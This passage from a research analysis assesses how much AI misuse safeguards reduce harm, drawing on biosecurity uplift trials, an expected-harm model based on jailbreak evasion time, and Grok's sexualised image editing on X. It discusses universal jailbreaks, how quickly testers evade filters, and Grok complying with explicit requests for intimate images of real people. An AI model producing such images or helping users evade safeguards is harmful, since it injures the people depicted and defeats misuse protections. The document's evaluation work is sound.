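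The models in this trial had safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants still had little difficulty getting sensitive information. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, though the evidence for this is thin. The researchers questioned participants after each task but did not ask about safeguards. Instead, they used AI to look for signs of difficulty in participants' written comments, and 89.6 percent is the share of AI users whose comments contained none. The same kind of analysis identified refusals by a model in the comments of 24.7 percent of AI users, but also of 22.1 percent of people working without AI, so it was probably unreliable. Many of the task questions also came from general biology tests, where there is little reason to block answers. When the researchers gave the virus design exercise directly to four models, two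 refused most or all of it.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers could deter attackers better than refusals do, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Such a safeguard could leave attackers worse off than if they had no AI, and so prevent more harm than the ceiling allows. It would also mislead honest researchers whose questions looked suspicious.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, very small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience worked at the bench to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which took about three days. Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. If ChatGPT had made no difference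 and the same four people had succeeded, at least three of them would have been in the ChatGPT group by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference.

| Trial | Measure | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
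| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Whole experiment at first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based problems | about 5% | over 17% |

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where each person gets stuck and what the AI contributes. A developer could use those records to decide which kinds of answer to restrict, but not to measure how much harm the restriction prevents, because that requires an estimate of how often people succeed with and without it.

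Companies have nevertheless acted on small trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, and Anthropic's trials were one reason it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections in 2025.

### Why the results diverge

Differences between models cannot explain much of the gap between the Active Site and Scale AI results, because both trials used models from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The tasks differed more, since a novice can copy a model's answer into a form but has to carry out an experiment by hand. Lab work requires what biologists call "tacit knowledge", meaning skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle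 cells.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the Active Site participants' chats and notebooks. In the cloning task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis found that only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 41 percent (12 of 29), not 21 percent (12 of 56), and fewer of the failures happened at the bench than had first seemed.

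The 41 percent figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. And more than half of those with a workable plan still failed, so both poor advice and lack of practical skill seem to have held participants back.

Researchers disagree about how hard the practical skills are to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak, who also write for SecureBio, argue that people can learn basic techniques such as sterile work in days with supervision or weeks without it. They accept that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience, but think the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Active Site's results partly support them, because 55 percent of novices without AI managed cell culture, a task the organisers had expected to be much harder. But very few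 of the same novices completed the whole sequence.

Participants also had trouble using the models well. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Heavier users of AI in that trial were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Los Alamos volunteers who tried a version of ChatGPT with video and audio before the main pilot found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that their equipment did not have. In the Scale AI trial, the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

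If bad advice was the participants' main obstacle, uplift will grow as models improve, and a filter that prevented little uplift in 2025 could prevent much more now. If the main obstacle was practical skill, better advice will make less difference. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, which suggests that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift. However, they compared only the advice and did not test new participants in a laboratory.

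A September 2026 review still draws on the mid-2025 trial for evidence of how much AI helps novices in the laboratory. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks. Earlier trials found little benefit even on those tasks. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant gain over using the internet, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. The review also mentions laboratory tests in which an AI-written script directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. Such robots could eventually make a user's lack of manual skill matter less.

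### Cost, timing and possible underestimation

Laboratory trials are slow compared with the release of new models. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site study, discussed its lessons in writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model.

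This schedule suits only decisions that a company can reverse. If a later trial finds high uplift, the company can tighten the safeguards, though it will have accepted some extra risk for a few months. The release of an open-weight model cannot be reversed, so the evidence would have to come before it.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti considers this comparable to the cost of leading biology tests for AI models, one of which cost $2.9 million. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, and a team of four spent more than a year on the project. Safeguards also take months to build, so Righetti advises companies to develop them before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

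Righetti also warns that such trials may underestimate real-world uplift. They measure the combination of what a model can do and how well participants can use it, and many people are slow to learn. Outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks, and could study in the evenings, which Active Site did not allow.

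Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Both groups had these advantages, which would have raised their success rates without necessarily changing the difference between the groups. AI might also help an attacker find suppliers or set up a laboratory, which the trial could not measure.

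### Novices and experts

Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that it studied the wrong people, because a more capable model helps experts before it helps novices, as experts ask better questions and notice wrong answers. By the time a trial finds that novices can complete a dangerous procedure, people with some training may have had useful help for years. Past attackers also had expertise. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, included trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

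Chan and colleagues likewise expect people with university training in biology to gain more than complete novices. They think specialists, who already have the basic skills, would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. On one test of virology troubleshooting, the best model answered 43.8 percent of questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1 percent correctly within their own specialities. This shows that a model can answer questions that experts get wrong, but not that an expert who consults it will complete an experiment.

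Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 1,000 people without biological training for every trained biologist, and the same tiny fraction of each group wants to cause mass harm. A gain of 0.1 percentage points in the novices' success rate would then add as many successful attacks as a gain of 100 points among the biologists. A gain far too small for any laboratory trial to detect could therefore matter, so a null result among novices is only limited reassurance. The comparison changes if intent is more common among experts or if their attacks would be deadlier.

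Expert trials will be harder to run. According to METR, experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Experts also differ widely in skill, so two small groups might be unequal from the start. Researchers could reduce this problem by having each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and comparing each person's results. The tasks would have to be equally difficult, and doing the first must not help much with the second.

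### A trial with three arms

Active Site compared people using unfiltered models with people using no AI. Scale AI and SecureBio made the same comparison with guarded models. The tasks and participants differed, so subtracting one result from the other would not give the effect of the safeguards. To measure that effect, a trial would randomly assign similar people to three groups: the internet without AI, the internet plus a guarded model, and the internet plus the same model unguarded.

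The no-AI arm is needed to interpret a null result. If people do equally well with the guarded and unguarded models, either the model had no help to give or the safeguard failed to hold it back. These hypothetical success rates show the difference:

| No AI | Guarded model | Unguarded model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | The model adds nothing, so there is nothing to hold back |
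| 5% | 5% | 10% | The safeguard removes all the uplift |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | The model helps and the safeguard does not stop it |

Adding a third arm should cost less than running a separate trial. Righetti notes that most of the costs are fixed, and that giving recruited participants another model is straightforward.

Choosing the task is harder. For safety, laboratory trials use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, but a filter designed to catch questions about weapons may let through questions about a harmless virus. People using the guarded model would then do as well as people using the unguarded one, and the safeguard would look useless. Researchers could avoid this by asking the developer for a test version of the filter that treats the stand-in task as forbidden. They would have to check that it was about as strict, and as easy to evade, as the real one. Alternatively, they could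 use sensitive questions in a secure computer-based trial and give up the laboratory work.

Participants should also be free to rephrase refused questions and try known jailbreaks, with a bonus for success to encourage them to persist. The GAO's investigators got past chatbots' safeguards in less than 12 hours, whereas an eight-week trial like Active Site's gives participants 156 hours in the laboratory. A safeguard that delays novices by a day might therefore have little effect on how many succeed.

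The trial would have to be large. To distinguish a success rate of 5 percent with the guarded model from 10 percent with the unguarded one, researchers can calculate the number of people needed in each arm, n, from

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10 and their average, p̄, is 0.075. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. The formula gives 1.086 ÷ 0.0025, or about 435 people per arm. Three arms would need about 1,305 people, more than eight times as many as Active Site had. At Active Site's average of roughly $12,400 per participant, the trial would cost about $16 million, or less if most costs are fixed.

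The number of participants needed per arm rises quickly as the difference in success rates shrinks. If the safeguard removed only part of the uplift, so that 7 percent succeeded with the guarded model and 10 percent with the unguarded one, researchers would need about 1,355 people per arm. To detect a rise from 5.0 to 5.1 percent, they would need about 750,000.

A trial needs fewer people if it measures a more common outcome. About 200 per arm would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one Active Site saw in cell culture. Measuring how far each person gets also helps, because it uses information from people who never finish. Researchers could therefore run a smaller trial on intermediate steps, but they would have to assume that people held back by a safeguard at an early step would otherwise have had some chance of completing the rest.

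## From blocking and added help to expected harm

A company deciding whether to withdraw a safeguard needs to use measurements of how hard the safeguard is to evade and how much help the AI adds to estimate harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), half of whom work at AISI, developed a method for this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They considered attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

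In this calculation, a safeguard works by wasting attackers' time. Attackers eventually give up, so the more time they lose to refusals and bans, the less likely they are to succeed before then.

### The formula

The calculation needs these inputs:

- Attempts per year (a): how many people try to cause the harm.
- Damage per success (D): the average damage, in deaths, money or any other unit.
- Time invested (t): how long an attacker keeps going. Attackers differ, so this is a distribution, f(t), and not a single number.
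- Success curve, p(t): the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. There is one curve for attackers without AI and another for attackers with the unguarded model.
- Request rate (Q): how many harmful requests an attacker makes per week with the unguarded model.
- Evasion time, E(r): the total time an attacker loses to safeguards in getting r requests answered.

Only the evasion time comes from a safeguard test. Experts on the threat estimate the rest. They use tests of the AI's capabilities to estimate the request rate and the unguarded success curve.

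Expected harm per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

with the integral running over all possible lengths of an attempt. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. Multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that by D gives the expected damage.

The guarded model needs a success curve too, which Clymer and colleagues derive from the unguarded one:

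p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker takes r/Q weeks to work through r requests with the unguarded model, and E(r) weeks longer with the guarded model. If 30 requests take three weeks of work and getting them past the safeguard takes another two, an attacker has the same chance of success after five weeks with the guarded model as after three weeks with the unguarded one.

### Uplift and the effect of withdrawal

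Clymer and colleagues define a product's uplift as expected harm with the guarded model minus expected harm with no AI. A company can use this figure to decide whether to release the product with its safeguards on. To decide whether to withdraw the safeguards, it needs the safeguard effect, which compares expected harm with and without them. A company that confuses the two measures could seriously misjudge the harm of removing a safeguard, because a very effective safeguard brings uplift close to zero, and removing it would do the most damage.

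The paper's printed equation for harm without AI mistakenly uses the unguarded model's success curve, although its definitions require the no-AI curve. Anyone who calculated uplift from the equation as printed would instead get the negative of the safeguard effect.

### A worked example

A hypothetical threat involves 10 attempts a year, each lasting 20 weeks, and each success causes 1,000 units of damage. Each week of work adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success without AI and 0.2 points with the unguarded model. The safeguard doubles the time the work takes, so 20 weeks with the guarded model achieve as much as 10 weeks with the unguarded one.

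| Situation | Chance of success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 × 0.05% = 1% | 10 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 100 |
| Guarded model | 10 × 0.2% = 2% | 10 × 1,000 × 0.02 = 200 |
| Unguarded model | 20 × 0.2% = 4% | 10 × 1,000 × 0.04 = 400 |

Withdrawing the safeguard adds 200 units of harm a year, raising the total from 200 to 400. The guarded product's uplift is 100 units, because the other 100 would occur without the product. For the same reason, even a perfect safeguard could prevent only 300 of the 400 units.

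Changing one input at a time shows how each affects the result:

| Change to the example | No AI | Guarded | Unguarded | Added by withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many attempts, or twice the damage | 200 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Attempts last 10 weeks | 50 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Chance without AI doubles to 0.1 points a week | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Chance with unguarded model doubles to 0.4 points a week | 100 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
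| Safeguard adds only 10% to the time needed | 100 | 364 | 400 | 36 |
| Safeguard quadruples the time needed | 100 | 100 | 400 | 300 |

Expected harm is proportional to the number of attempts and the damage per success, and both are hard to estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change a type of ransomware attack. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. A tenfold error in either quantity would change the 200 units to 20 or 2,000, but withdrawal would still double the harm, so the ratio is more trustworthy than the total. However, a company can't tell from the ratio alone whether the extra harm is tolerable.

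The effect of evasion time depends heavily on whether attackers lose it once or repeatedly. AISI's specialists needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak in one of their tests. An attempt in the example takes 800 hours, at 40 hours a week. If an attacker lost seven of those hours just once, withdrawing the safeguard would add only 3.5 units of harm. But if the company fixed every jailbreak overnight, the attacker would spend seven hours of each eight-hour day finding a new one. They would do better without the AI, so withdrawing the safeguard would add the full 300 units.

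The hypothetical developer in the paper updates its safeguards every 24 hours. In practice, repairs can be slower. Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that fixing privately reported jailbreaks had taken longer than it had hoped. A company that kept its filters but stopped repairing them could therefore lose most of their benefit.

The example also assumes that success becomes steadily more likely with each week of work, but many projects have a minimum length. Suppose nobody could succeed with less than 12 weeks of unguarded help. A safeguard that reduced 20 weeks to the equivalent of 10 would then remove all the benefit of the AI for an attacker who stopped at 20 weeks. An attacker willing to spend 40 weeks would still get the equivalent of 20, which is more than the minimum. The formula therefore needs the whole distribution of attackers' patience, not just the average.

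### Why harm rises with a delay

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards. Attackers begin at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears that makes the guarded model behave like the unguarded one from then on. Attackers who have already started keep their progress and continue at the faster pace the unguarded model allows. With the paper's example settings, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, then levelled off at a higher rate.

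In the worked example, harm rises gradually after the company withdraws the safeguard, because attackers who finish soon afterwards did most of their work while it was in place. If successful attackers do their damage at the end of their 20 weeks, someone who finishes four weeks after the withdrawal has had 16 slow weeks and four fast ones, which gives a 2.4 percent chance of success instead of 2 percent. Harm is then 240 units a year. It reaches 300 after ten weeks and the full 400 only after 20. Even a company that could measure harm perfectly would see only a fifth of the eventual increase if it checked after a month.

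Restoring the safeguard also takes time to reduce harm, because attackers keep what they learned during the lapse. If the company reversed its decision after four weeks, the lapse would still add about 15 units of harm in total (200 × 4/52), nine tenths of it after the safeguard was back.

The three-month delay in the simulation depends on the example settings, so it is not a general estimate. The published pseudo-code also appears to count attackers' earlier progress twice once the safeguard has failed. If the program that produced the paper's chart does the same, simulated harm rises too quickly and the correct delay is longer. The delay would be much shorter for other threats. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer one month to respond to a failure, but note that this would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

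### Deterrence

The formula assumes the same number of attempts with and without the safeguard, so it accounts for attempts that the safeguard causes to fail but not for any attempts it deters.

Evidence that warnings can do this comes from search engines and pornography sites. Google shows a notice above the results when someone appears to be searching for child sexual abuse material. In February 2025, in eleven regions, it replaced a notice about reporting such material with one about the consequences of looking for it and where to get help. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a difference-in-differences analysis of search logs and found that the new notice reduced further searches of this kind in the same session by 3.8 percentage points compared with the old one.

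That figure is the advantage of one warning over another, so the effect of having a warning at all could be larger. But it covers a single session on one search engine, and some of those people may have searched elsewhere or come back later. The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation* reports that a warning message and chatbot on Pornhub's UK site also reduced searches for illegal material. The foundation developed the chatbot with another charity. Umbach and colleagues add that 82 percent of the users who received the warning did not search for illegal material again in that session, though some of them would have stopped anyway.

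Someone planning a months-long attack is probably harder to deter than someone typing a search, so these percentages can't be applied to weapons or ransomware. They do show that the number of attempts can change, so the formula would need separate numbers of attempts for the guarded and unguarded models. If the safeguard in the example deterred one attacker in ten, nine attempts a year would remain and guarded harm would be 180 units, so withdrawal would add 220 units of harm. If news of the withdrawal instead attracted five new attackers, unguarded harm would rise to 600 units and withdrawal would add 400.

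Murray and colleagues estimated how AI changes four factors in nine cyberattack scenarios: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. No single factor explained most of the added risk across the scenarios, and the estimated number of attacks grew most for phishing and data breaches. The exact sizes deserve little weight, because an AI model standing in for experts supplied most of the estimates, and human experts predicted much larger increases in risk in the one scenario they also assessed. Still, a calculation that treats a safeguard only as a delay could miss much of its effect on phishing, because it leaves out changes in the number of attacks.

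### Other assumptions

Clymer and colleagues also assume that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. This ignores that AI could make a successful attack more damaging. The assumption also fits monitoring awkwardly. The paper converts an account ban into extra hours, which is reasonable if the attacker can open another account. But the developer in the paper also reports serious cases to the authorities, and an arrest ends the attempt. If police stopped a quarter of the attackers who used the guarded model, expected harm with that model would fall from 200 to 150, and withdrawing the safeguards would add 250.

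The formula probably overstates the benefit of safeguards because it also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not the safeguard is on. If each answer took a long time to get, a sensible attacker would ask only the most important questions and look up the rest. Suppose a tenth of the requests provide three quarters of the AI's help. An attacker who made only those requests would lose a tenth as much time to the safeguard. Harm with the safeguard on would then be about 295 instead of 200, and withdrawing it would add only about 105.

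The approach works best for projects that need many answers over weeks or months, because each answer is another chance for the safeguard to cause delay. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm. Someone who wants one fake nude image needs to get past the filter only once. For such harms, the share of requests that get through is a better guide than the hours an attacker loses, and the company has little time to respond. The argument is also harder to make when there are many routes to the same kind of harm, since testers may leave out the one an attacker would use.

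### The case for using a rough model

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Without one, a company has to judge by intuition whether, say, 30 hours of delay is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that developers could make release decisions more transparent if they knew what level of safeguard performance corresponds to a given level of risk.

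Estimates from an uncertain model can also look more precise than they are. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied a similar formula to cyberattacks, multiplying attempts, chance of success and damage for each type of attack. They estimated that offering a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview to the public would add about $68 billion of harm a year. They represented safeguards and access limits with a single multiplier, set at 1 for public access, lower for vetted customers and possibly higher for open-weight models. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access.

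Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the multipliers without a source. They also count no benefit from defenders' use of AI, and their total scales with an estimate of the annual cost of global cybercrime that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They claim strongly only that public access adds more than $1 billion, which holds across that range. This result does not help a company decide whether to loosen a particular safeguard, because that decision depends on how much loosening it would change the multiplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers.

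### Safety cases

Clymer and colleagues designed the calculation as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Their main claim is that the assistant with its safeguards does not raise expected harm above a threshold. They support this with other claims, including that the test requests are representative, that the testers are at least as skilled as the attackers, and that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in the product. The developer also promises to keep testing after release and to correct any dangerous deployment within a month.

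Such a case errs on the side of caution when a company is deciding whether to release a guarded product, but the same choices can make the company underestimate the harm of removing the safeguard. Professional testers usually get past safeguards faster than novices would. If testers needed twice as long with the safeguard and real attackers would need four times as long, the company would estimate harm with the safeguard at 200 units when it was really 100. It would then conclude that withdrawal, which raises harm to 400 units, adds 200 when it really adds 300.

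The safety case also assumes that the company will keep its safeguards for as long as the product is available. It supports this with the company's own procedures and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. This assumption is one of the weaker parts of the argument, because several companies have already dropped their own commitments.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report makes an argument of this kind about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic assumes that non-experts would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact. It admits that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It expects its filters to reduce risk even then, but is less confident of this.

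Anthropic had little evidence for drawing a success curve. In a two-day trial, people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25 percent for people with only the internet. All the participants still made critical errors. Anthropic noted that it is hard to tell from such results how much the model would help with a real project lasting months, and it described the risk as "very low but not negligible" instead of giving a number.

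Six months later, Anthropic corrected that assessment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, its bioweapon filters had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so the company had to search the raw transcripts afterwards. An AI review flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

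Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reasoning again assumes that attackers need sustained help. The finding is also weak evidence of what would happen if the company turned the filters off for the public, because would-be attackers are rare and there may be none among 50,000 paid contractors. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps existed elsewhere.

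## What was measured when safeguards changed on Grok and on companion chatbots

Estimates of expected harm depend heavily on guesses about how people behave. For some harms, researchers can instead count what happened when a company changed a safeguard on a product with millions of users. They call such a change a natural experiment if it was not made for research but still lets them compare similar cases.

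The best-documented example is image editing by Grok on the social media platform X. Users' requests and Grok's replies are public posts, so outsiders can count the images. That count is also a close measure of harm, because the images themselves cause most of it.

### The changes of December 2025 and January 2026

X opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo and tell Grok to put the person in a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online abuse, says the editing feature launched on December 29, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. On December 31 Elon Musk, who owns X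 and Grok's developer xAI, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature soared.

After an international outcry, X restricted the feature twice. On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. On January 14 or 15, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images.

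The launch counts as a withdrawal if comparable products had a safeguard that Grok lacked. Virginia argues that they did, because most major developers designed their products to prevent users from making sexualised images. In its reply, the company blamed people who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). But simple, direct requests were enough to produce the images that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, collected in late December, according to its report *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

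### How many images Grok made

In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images Grok published, using data from an analytics company. Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the next nine days, from December 31 to January 8. The reporters estimated that at least 41 percent of the images from the second period, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

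The Times does not report how many of the 311,762 earlier images were sexualised, but even if all of them were, the later 1.8 million would be nearly six times as many.

There is less information about how far the number of images fell. Conger and colleagues report that the limit to paying users reduced the number significantly, but they give no figure. According to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, a group of attorneys general wrote that xAI's measures "appear to have reduced the volume".

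Two studies offer an indirect sign that the volume stayed down. *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report (Bouchaud, 2026), found that at least a quarter of posts mentioning Grok in the last week of December were requests for an image. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) found that only 2.5 percent of about two million public Grok conversations, collected between February 19 and March 27, contained an image that Grok had made. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts requests and the second counts finished images, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that images had become a much smaller part of Grok's public use.

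### What share of the images was sexualised

Several groups estimated the sexualised share, mostly by having AI models label the images:

- Conger and colleagues ran two models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and reviewed a selection by hand.
- The CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.
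- Bouchaud had a Google model label another 20,000 and checked 100 of them by hand.
- Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, analysed a single day's output, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*.

| Source | Period | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
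| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | A person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% |
| AI Forensics | January 13 to 14 | A person in minimal attire | under 10% |
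| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | An explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | 2.94% to 3.05% |

The estimates for the peak differ partly because their definitions differ. The CCDH counted men and children as well as women, so its figure should be higher than the Times's. The daily totals are closer together than the percentages. Oh's count of 6,700 sexualised images an hour comes to about 161,000 a day, compared with averages of 200,000 from the Times's estimate and 273,000 from the CCDH's.

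None of the definitions used for the peak takes into account whether the person in the picture consented. Fontana and colleagues came closer to measuring consent. An AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 image conversations they could analyse, and a researcher reviewed every flagged case. The researcher confirmed that in 1,526 conversations, or 3.05 percent of those analysed, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture, the share is 2.94 percent.

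The CCDH's definition could count a picture of a woman in swimwear even if nobody had requested anything intimate, so the difference between 65 percent of images and 3 percent does not measure a fall in abuse. Fontana and colleagues also draw no conclusion about whether abuse rose or fell, because all their data come from after the restrictions.

The sample includes only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so 3 percent is not the rate at which Grok's safeguards failed. If 10 of 100 image requests were abusive and a filter stopped 7 of those 10, about 3 percent of the resulting images (3 of 93) would be abusive, even though the filter missed 30 percent of the abusive requests. Fontana and colleagues also had to exclude 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, possibly because X had removed some of them. If all 1,436 had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8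 percent.

### Which restriction could have changed which number

The number of sexualised images is the total number of images multiplied by the share that is sexualised. Charging for the feature mainly reduces the total, because fewer people can use it. Charging changes the share only if paying users ask for different things than other users. A ban on revealing images mainly reduces the share, although it also lowers the total if people who wanted such images stop asking.

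AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay for their status, made 22 percent of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If they had kept making as many images as before, the limit would have cut the total by 78 percent. If the sexualised share of those images also fell from 53 percent to under 10 percent, the number of sexualised images would have dropped to less than 5 percent of the original (0.22 × 10/53 ≈ 4 percent). The true figure could be higher, since some people may have subscribed to keep their access.

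AI Forensics measured the fall in the share on January 13 and 14, just before or on the day that X announced its ban, so the fall is hard to attribute to the announcement. The limit to paying users could have caused it only if those users had rarely asked for revealing images before. If their share had been 10 percent in late December, everyone else's would have had to be about 65 percent to give the overall figure of 53 percent. A difference that large is possible but unlikely. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users repeatedly targeted, told Nolan that many of the accounts responsible already had verified status. X probably switched on a filter some days before announcing it. AI Forensics also took the fall as a sign of new safeguards, and could check this by calculating the late-December share for verified users alone.

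Users also adapted to the ban. Conger and colleagues found that after the ban Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In Fontana and colleagues' later sample, only 5 percent of the abusive conversations involved swapping someone's clothes for swimwear, while 54 percent involved a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. A measure based on bikinis and underwear would miss some of these images and exaggerate the ban's success.

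Virginia contends in its lawsuit that the limit to paying users did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". The company replies that it acted promptly to tighten its protections. The measurements are consistent with a large reduction in abuse, but they also show that it continued for at least two months after the ban. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 839 users obtained the 1,526 abusive results, and nine of those users obtained a fifth of them. If X had permanently banned each user after the first confirmed case, and nobody had opened a new account, 687 cases (45 percent) would not have happened.

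### Rival explanations

Musk's posts probably explain part of the rise, because they advertised the feature to a huge audience. The 14-fold increase in images therefore reflects a new feature, publicity and a missing filter. With a filter, Grok might still have made millions of pictures, most of them harmless. But an end to the publicity cannot explain the fall, because Musk kept promoting Grok until free use was limited. He published or reshared at least 30 celebratory posts about it on January 7 and 8, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

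Interest might also have faded without any restriction. The fad was undressing people, so if users had tired of it, both the total number of images and the sexualised share would have dropped. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people were still asking Grok for bikini images after the ban and not getting them. Researchers could measure how much of the fall was due to boredom by counting requests, which are also public posts, as well as images. The filter was responsible if requests held steady while images fell, but if both fell, users had lost interest or given up.

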